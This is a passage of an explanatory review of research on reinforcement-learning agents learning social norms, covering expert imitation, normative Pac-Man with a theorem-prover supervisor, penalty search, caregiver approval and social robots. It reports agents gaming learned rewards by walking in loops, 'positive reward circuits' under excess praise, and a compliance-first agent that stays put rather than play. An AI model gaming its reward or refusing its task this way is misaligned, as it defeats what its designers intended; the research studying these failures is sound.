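When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for a wrong tile, agents explored for themselves and did not come to rely on experts. Penalties for mistakes during exploration can therefore encourage an agent to watch others, but by themselves they may only teach it to stand still. The agent also needs some way to learn from what it sees.

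The initial training was still long. One run took 1.5 million episodes, or 375 million steps, with three agents training together. But afterwards, the agents could follow new experts in unfamiliar environments without further training. They did better than agents that had trained alone, including in a maze and in a version of Goal Cycle with four tiles and six possible orders.

The experts had needed help too, because they could not learn with the full penalty from the start. Ndousse and colleagues trained them with a light penalty first and then increased it. This supports the idea that a lighter initial penalty might have helped the café networks.

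### What remains when the expert leaves

Learning to follow experts can leave an agent dependent on them. In one Goal Cycle run, an agent could initially solve the task alone, but its solo performance declined after about 500,000 episodes with experts. When the researchers changed its training to 75% solo episodes, it learned both to follow experts and to solve the task alone. It did better alone than agents that had never trained with an expert.

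Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, studied the same problem with much shorter training. Their agents search a 10-by-10 grid for rewards, first for ten episodes with an expert and then for ten alone. An episode lasts at most 40 steps, so each learner takes at most 800 steps in total. The expert had practised for 120 episodes in the same grid.

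The study compares two ways of using the expert's behaviour:

- **Decision biasing** makes the learner more likely to move towards the expert, without directly changing its estimates of what actions are worth.
- **Value shaping** adds a bonus to the learner's estimate for any action that it sees the expert take.

Keßler and colleagues tested value shaping and decision biasing with both ordinary Q-learning and a version that also learns a map of the environment and uses it to practise in simulation. With value shaping, both types of learner reached the expert's level during the first ten episodes and stayed there after the expert left. With decision biasing, the ordinary Q-learner's performance dropped sharply once the expert left, and it did worse than a Q-learner that had never seen an expert. The learner with a map kept improving and eventually overtook the agents that used value shaping.

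An agent can therefore behave well by following an expert without learning much. The ordinary Q-learner had gone to the right places, but its own estimates were too poor for it to find them again. The tuning may have exaggerated the collapse. The researchers chose the social learners' settings to maximise reward over the ten episodes with the expert, which favours relying heavily on it, but they tuned the solo learners for all 20 episodes.

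These agents were looking for rewards in a grid with no forbidden acts. With value shaping, a learner picks up what the expert does but doesn't lower the value of what the expert avoids. A newcomer trained this way might learn where people queue and still push in when it finds a shortcut.

### Norms supplied by a designer

A designer can also write the norm down. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) does this for Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can temporarily eat ghosts for 200 points each. The norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person isn't benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. A theorem prover, a program that derives logical conclusions, uses these rules to work out which actions are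 forbidden in the current situation.

A norm-guided agent receives a penalty during training whenever the theorem prover finds that its action was forbidden. For a supervised agent, the prover removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before each move. In these experiments, supervision applied only during the test games, so it couldn't prevent violations during training.

The first version of the game has a 5-by-3 grid and one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

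| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Plain Q-learning, supervised | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided and supervised | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Supervision alone prevents every violation but leaves the agent with a plan it can't carry out. The agent has learned to chase ghosts through plain Q-learning, and the supervisor intervenes only when the agent is about to eat one. The norm-guided agent has learned to play without eating ghosts, so it wins more often, but it still eats a ghost about once every seven games. Combining norm guidance with supervision works best because the supervisor rarely has to correct the agent.

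Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter for identifying fully compliant policies. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected loss from violations, so the same policies still have the smallest loss. The designer therefore doesn't need to choose a penalty weight if the agent always puts compliance first, but still does if the agent adds the two objectives together.

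An agent that puts compliance first may fail to do its task. In a larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld's agents estimated values from a few hand-made features instead of a complete table. The agent that gave compliance strict priority stayed in its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost. The norm-guided agent that used a weighted sum instead won 92% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for plain Q-learning.

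Stating the norm precisely was sometimes not enough, because the agent also needed features that let it apply the norm. When Neufeld allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the norm-guided agent still avoided both. One of its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After Neufeld replaced this with a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and only 0.02 orange ones.

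### Searching for the right penalties

A table of action values becomes impractical as environments grow. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) instead uses neural networks in a version of normative restraining bolts, the framework whose penalties previously required trial and error. The designer describes each violation in a formal language, and a program turns the description into a small state machine that tracks the part of the agent's history that matters for the norm. In the main experiments, the network receives the machine's current state along with 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts.

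In the café, the networks couldn't detect whether they had already visited a marked zone. A state machine could record the visit, but the designer has to know the norm to build it, so it wouldn't help an agent that has to discover the norm.

The new Pac-Man maze has 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Under the simplest norm, which forbids eating any ghost, a deep Q-network trained for 2.5 million steps and then committed about 0.009 violations per game. A network without the norm ate 3.7 ghosts per game. The compliant agent averaged 869 points instead of 1,490, but it won 93% of its games compared with 84%. Most of the difference in score comes from the ghosts, since eating 3.7 of them earns 742 points.

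More complicated norms took up to 20 million steps. One norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which conflicts with the ban on eating ghosts. The designers gave the requirement priority, so the ideal agent eats one ghost early and no others. A deep Q-network failed to meet the requirement in 41% of games and won 18%. PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, failed to meet it in fewer than 4% of games and won 82%.

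When the agents learned from images of the maze instead of ready-made features, they could follow the simpler norms, but training failed on the remaining combinations. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delayed penalty. An agent that ignores a ghost is penalized only when its score reaches 100, after it has made many other moves. Giving the agent the state of the norm doesn't remove this credit assignment problem.

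The penalties came from an automated search. For each set of norms, it tested 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points and trained five agents with each. The best penalty for the simplest norm was 1,637 points, about eight times the reward for eating a ghost. At 2.5 million steps per agent, this search took 1.25 billion steps. For norms that need 20 million steps, it would take 10 billion, or about 2,500 hours on a single processor core at the reported speed.

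The search replaces most of the manual tuning, but the designer still has to define a good result. Neufeld and colleagues score each agent by combining its game score with its compliance, and give more important norms more weight. In one case, increasing this weight improved compliance with the most important norm slightly but caused many more violations of a less important one. The designer chooses between these outcomes when defining the score, before the search begins.

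### Extracting principles from human behaviour

People sometimes follow a norm without being able to state it, so nobody can write it down. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* tries to recover such norms from a game in which a pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, both lose their points, and the pedestrian is penalized 150 and the driver 100.

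The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the successful ones with the rest. In the best games, the likely outcome became clear early, one player claimed priority while the other gave way, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. The researchers based three principles on these patterns: predictability, aligned values and awareness of advantage.

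The researchers turned each principle into something an agent can calculate. For predictability, a neural network estimates the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the driver goes first and that they collide. The uncertainty is then

h = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is about 1.58. If one has a 90% probability and the others 5% each, h falls to about 0.57. An agent can therefore make the game more predictable by signalling early whether it intends to stop.

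For the tests with people, the researchers trained a small, fast network to copy a language model that had these principles in its prompt. When people played with this network, the pair's combined score was nearly four times as high as when they played with a version that lacked the principles, and 43% higher than when two people played together.

Agents trained to copy human players did worse than the agent with the principles. Among the imitators, those that saw only the best games did worse than those that also saw less successful ones. The researchers suggest that an agent trained only on successful games never learns how to recover when coordination starts to fail. The supermarket learner could have the same weakness, since its demonstrations show how to reach the baskets but not what to do after a mistake.

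The principles describe how to coordinate at a crossing, where a collision penalises both players, but not how to recognise what a particular community forbids. These agents' success is therefore better evidence that well-chosen principles help than that agents learn norms quickly.

### Where the costs go

Each kind of help removes a different cost, and most of them shift at least part of it to somebody else or to an earlier stage:

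| Help | Cost it reduces for the learner | Where the cost moves |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket demonstrations | About 1,500 episodes of practice, and the violations during them | A demonstrator that trained for 2,500 episodes and committed violations of its own |
| A list of candidate norms | Samples, since most true norms take 300 steps or fewer | The designer's work on the list and world model, more computation, and false norms |
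| Experts nearby in Goal Cycle | Penalties for exploring | The experts, and 375 million steps of training to learn how to use them |
| A written norm as a training signal | The work of deciding case by case which acts to punish | The designer's work on the rules and features, and violations during training |
| A supervisor during use | Nearly all remaining violations | A check before every move, and lost games if the agent hasn't trained for the norm |
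| Automated penalty search | Manual tuning | Billions of additional training steps |
| Principles from human games | The work of discovering how to coordinate | The 96 participants, and the researchers who turned their behaviour into formulas |

Whether help reduces the total effort depends largely on how often it can be reused. A hundred newcomers can learn from the same demonstrations, but a penalty search for a norm that applies in only one place may take more effort than it saves.

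A change in the norm would also affect these methods differently. The Bayesian learner could lower its belief in the old norm and adopt the new one, provided the new one is on its list. Designers who use a theorem prover could edit the rule at once, and a supervisor would enforce the new version from the next move, but the agent would need more training to play well under it. The supermarket learner would adapt worst to a new prohibition, because its algorithm would still list the forbidden act as permitted even after many new demonstrations in which nobody performs it.

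## Learning from a person's approval: simulated caregivers and robots

A person can also teach an agent by rewarding behaviour they approve of. Nobody has to write the norm down, but every sample takes some of the person's time, and the rewards stop when they leave. Researchers have therefore often simulated the person or given the agent very little to learn.

### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies what happens when approval stops. An agent searches for a green square on a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points each time it moves forward, but nothing for turning in place. A simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the square, and a new random grid then appears. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, while the agent continues to learn.

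Performance rose steadily and levelled off near the optimum when the caregiver stayed throughout, but quickly fell to zero when the caregiver left. This is because a trip with five forward steps earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 points if the caregiver is there and loses 0.225 if not. Turning on the spot earns 0, the best possible return once the approval has gone.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. It trains on the rewards that the agent received while the caregiver was present, and later supplies a reward of its own:

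U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment (here, the step cost), R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. Over ten runs, agents with this internal reward kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped in harder grids. After training with one obstacle, agents moved to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than agents with learning switched off. They did not differ significantly from agents that received the caregiver's real reward, although ten runs may be too few to detect a small difference. Predicting whether the next step will earn approval is easier than planning a whole route, so the prediction can still be right in a grid where the old route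 fails.

However, the caregiver has to stay long enough for the second network to learn to predict rewards accurately. When that network trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the square less often, because it had learned to walk in loops that the network wrongly rewarded. In the main setting, each doubling of the number of observed rewards cut the network's squared prediction error about tenfold, so the internal reward could be much less accurate if the caregiver left a little early.

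Another experiment tested behavior closer to a social norm. The caregiver rewarded the learner when another agent reached its goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, agents without an internal reward stopped helping, while agents with one continued. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder. A simple learner would then learn to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anybody.

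### Why a good learning phase is not enough

To find out whether an agent will keep up a behaviour without the caregiver's approval, the experimenter has to remove the approval and let the agent go on learning. High reward in the learning phase can't show this, because agents with and without an internal reward learn from exactly the same rewards until the caregiver leaves. A test with learning switched off can't show it either, because the agent repeats what it last learned whether or not anyone rewards it.

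This also limits the evidence from the berry game, where agents avoided the poisonous berry in an empty room. Their learning was switched off, so the test doesn't show how long they would have kept avoiding it without enforcement.

After the feedback stops, though, an agent may keep obeying a prohibition for longer than it keeps seeking praise. It discovers on its next trip that the praise has stopped, but it has to commit the forbidden act again to discover that the penalty has stopped. The less it explores, the longer it is likely to go on complying.

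### How people give praise

The simulated caregiver is consistent and does not tire. Its 6,000 episodes contain 120,000 steps, which a person watching one step per second would need about 33 hours to observe. People also give rewards in ways that a standard learning algorithm can misinterpret.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, untrained people taught a simulated robot a new task, and their feedback was biased towards praise. They also used rewards to suggest what the robot should do next, but the algorithm treated every reward as a judgement of what the robot had just done. *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab project page on this line of research, adds that people changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the agent better.

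*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 17% of participants kept praising an agent that was playing Tetris terribly. In the paper's own pilot study, 14 people judged recordings of a robot arm, half of which showed it failing. Participants gave more positive than negative feedback with both of the faces tested, 2.65 times as much when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 times as much when it had a plainer one. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

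Too much praise can stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Suppose a person praises two moves in three and criticises the third, and praise adds one point while criticism subtracts one. The agent earns an average of a third of a point per move. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking in circles forever is worth about 33 points, while a ten-move trip that ends at the goal is worth 3.2. Eggers and colleagues call such a loop a "positive reward circuit". When a user often praises poor actions, their remedy turns some of the praise into criticism at random, which improved returns in a few small trials. But the algorithm identifies poor actions from a separate task reward, which an agent trying to learn a norm from people's reactions doesn't have.

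Trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current ability rather than absolute performance, according to the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The review recommends treating such feedback as an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the agent's current behaviour.

For example, suppose a trainer values queueing at 1 and pushing in at −1. If an agent queues 10% of the time, its average is −0.8, so queueing earns praise of 1.8. Once it queues 90% of the time, its average is 0.8 and the praise falls to 0.2. An algorithm that treats praise as an ordinary reward would lower its estimate of queueing's value. If queueing takes effort, the agent might stop doing it.

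A caregiver who gives less and less praise is in effect leaving gradually, which is sensible from the trainer's point of view. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) recommends reducing praise because the trainer then has less to do as the agent improves, and no separate training phase is needed. People also give less feedback over time because they become bored or tired, according to Akalin and Loutfi's survey, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2021).

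*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a trainer gave advice and how consistent the advice was. Consistency mattered much more than frequency, and when consistency was only 75%, additional advice slightly reduced the reward agents collected.

### A robot that offers handshakes

A sensor can do some of the trainer's work. *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) describes a humanoid robot called Pepper that learned when to offer people a handshake in a cafeteria, a reception area and other public places. It learned for about four hours a day over 14 days. A touch sensor under its woollen glove detected whether anyone accepted. The robot received 1 point for a successful handshake, lost 0.1 for a failed attempt and received nothing for other actions.

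The network started with random weights, but the designers had already programmed most of the behaviour. The robot had four complete actions: waiting, looking towards a person, waving and offering its hand. It could turn towards sounds and movements, follow people with its head, say "Hello" and grip a hand that touched its own. The network only had to choose among the four actions, using the last eight greyscale and depth images from the robot's cameras.

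The robot took 13,938 steps. It averaged only one about every 14 seconds, partly because its wireless connection was slow. The designers had planned to reduce the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over 28,000 steps, but the experiment ended halfway through, when the share was still about 55%. By this schedule, the robot chose roughly 10,800 of its actions at random, including about 2,700 handshake offers made regardless of what the person was doing.

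Qureshi and colleagues then tested the network on 4,480 new frames, enough for 560 situations of eight frames each. Three volunteers judged its choices, and a majority approved 95.3% of them. The test was fairly lenient, because the volunteers saw each choice before judging it and more than one action could be appropriate.

In a follow-up study, *Show, Attend and Interact* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017), only 48% of the trained robot's handshake attempts with people in public succeeded. A second network, trained on the same 14 days of data, also turned the robot towards whatever part of the scene the network was attending to. Its accuracy on the test images was almost identical to the first network's, at 95.2%, but 74% of its handshake attempts succeeded. The volunteers' judgements of recorded scenes therefore missed something important to people facing the robot. Some attempts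 failed because the robot couldn't remember whom it had already greeted and kept offering its hand to the same person.

The researchers also trained five networks with different penalties for a failed handshake. With no penalty, the robot always tried to shake hands. With a penalty of 1, it was reluctant to try. A simple calculation shows why. If a person accepts with probability *p* and the penalty weight is λ, an offer earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average. Ignoring later rewards, it is worth making only if

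p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a failed handshake | Chance of acceptance at which an offer breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

The first network succeeded in 48% of its attempts in public. At that rate, the average attempt would lose points under a penalty of 1, so a robot could do better by keeping its hand down, much as the café networks did better by waiting. The volunteers liked the robot's choices best when the penalty was 0.1. The reward came from the sensor, but people still had to judge which penalty made the robot behave acceptably.

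The sensor also measures handshakes rather than approval. The robot gets a full point when someone accepts an unwelcome handshake out of politeness, and it loses nothing for waving at a person who wants to be left alone.

### Learning to walk among people

Moving politely through a crowd takes many more steps to learn. Baghi and Dudek used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, instead of live approval. Their examples were recorded pedestrian paths. In each simulated episode, the agent replaced one pedestrian and had to reach that person's destination.

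The new method converged after about 100,000 interactions, while an earlier method had barely begun to converge at 10 million. At 0.04 seconds per simulation step, 100,000 interactions take 67 minutes of walking and 10 million take more than four and a half days. The new method reuses stored walks, while the earlier one needs new practice walks each time it revises the inferred reward.

Both methods started with the recordings, so neither figure measures learning from scratch. The researchers measured convergence by how closely the agent's movements matched the pedestrians' on average, which doesn't directly show whether people would approve. For comparison, they trained an agent with a hand-written reward for reaching the goal and avoiding others. It did not learn to navigate without collisions in 400,000 training iterations, although it might have with a better reward.

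Akalin and Loutfi explain that much of this training takes place in simulation because real interactions are slow, tire the participants and wear out the robot, while a simulation can run much faster than real time. People also have little patience for the random actions an untrained agent must take to explore.

Simulations lack a reliable model of how people react. Baghi and Dudek's pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, so they never step aside, hesitate or complain. The trained agents came too close to others less often than the real pedestrians had, but they weren't necessarily more polite. The difference may be because many of the pedestrians were walking in groups. Baghi and Dudek left tests on a real robot for later.

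Designers who simulate people's reactions must decide in advance what those people will object to. In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot to join two people in conversation. Formulas determined how the people moved to keep a comfortable distance, and the robot lost points when it forced them to move. It could therefore learn to respect the distances in the formulas, but not a custom the designers had left out.

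Some of this learning transferred to a real Pepper robot. Twelve participants rated its approach as more polite, more sociable and less rude than movements generated directly from an earlier set of formulas. Their ratings of how human-like it was did not differ significantly. The robot did not learn from their reactions, so the study measures approval only after training.

A real robot also has poorer information than a simulated one. Even in simulation, before encountering any real people, Gao and colleagues' best agent with a camera and knowledge of its own speed scored 79.8% on a scale where a random agent scores 0% and an agent that knows everyone's exact position scores 100%.

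### Live feedback since 2025

Researchers have long tried to train agents on a community's live approval. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues trained a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online community. Over five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about 12 each. This is far less feedback than the simulated caregiver could give in its 120,000 steps.

More recent studies get more out of live feedback by giving the robot less to learn. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and recorded more than 1,400 encounters. A pretrained language model supplied the dialogue, and the robot learned only which of six speaking styles to use. Each style combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

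The robot counted each style's successes and failures. Before each encounter, it drew a plausible success rate for every style from these counts and used the style with the highest rate. With this method, called Thompson sampling, the robot tries uncertain options often at first and gradually favours the successful ones.

The researchers tested three definitions of success, with about 480 encounters for each:

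| What counted as success | Style used most often | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor gave a rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0%) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| The conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| The conversation had at least two exchanges | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

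Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of the reward determines which style the robot learns, but some of the differences between styles are too small to establish which is best. When the goal was thanks or a goodbye, four styles each succeeded in 33% to 39% of about 100 encounters, a spread that chance could explain. The result was clearer for slow or fast speech with detailed answers, which never succeeded in 17 attempts. Even with only six styles and hundreds of encounters, the robot learned which styles to avoid more reliably than which was best.

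The study also doesn't show how much the robot improved by learning. The researchers collected data with randomly chosen styles for comparison, but mostly on holidays, when the mall had different visitors. And the feedback took a lot of work, because for two of the three rewards, three researchers watched each encounter live and voted on whether it had succeeded.

Other recent robots get more information from each piece of feedback, or collect it in advance. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm in ordinary language, and the robot learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. Unlike a single number, a sentence can identify what was wrong. But the participants saw the desired movement beside the robot's current one, so they were explaining a known target rather than judging by their own norms. They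 also watched the arm in simulation, because some of the comparison methods moved it erratically.

*HALO* (2025) avoids live training by learning a navigation reward from people's yes-or-no answers about recorded scenes, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in danger. Annotators can save effort by keeping the same answers from frame to frame until something changes. But they judge what an expert did in the recordings, so they can't react to new mistakes the trained robot makes.
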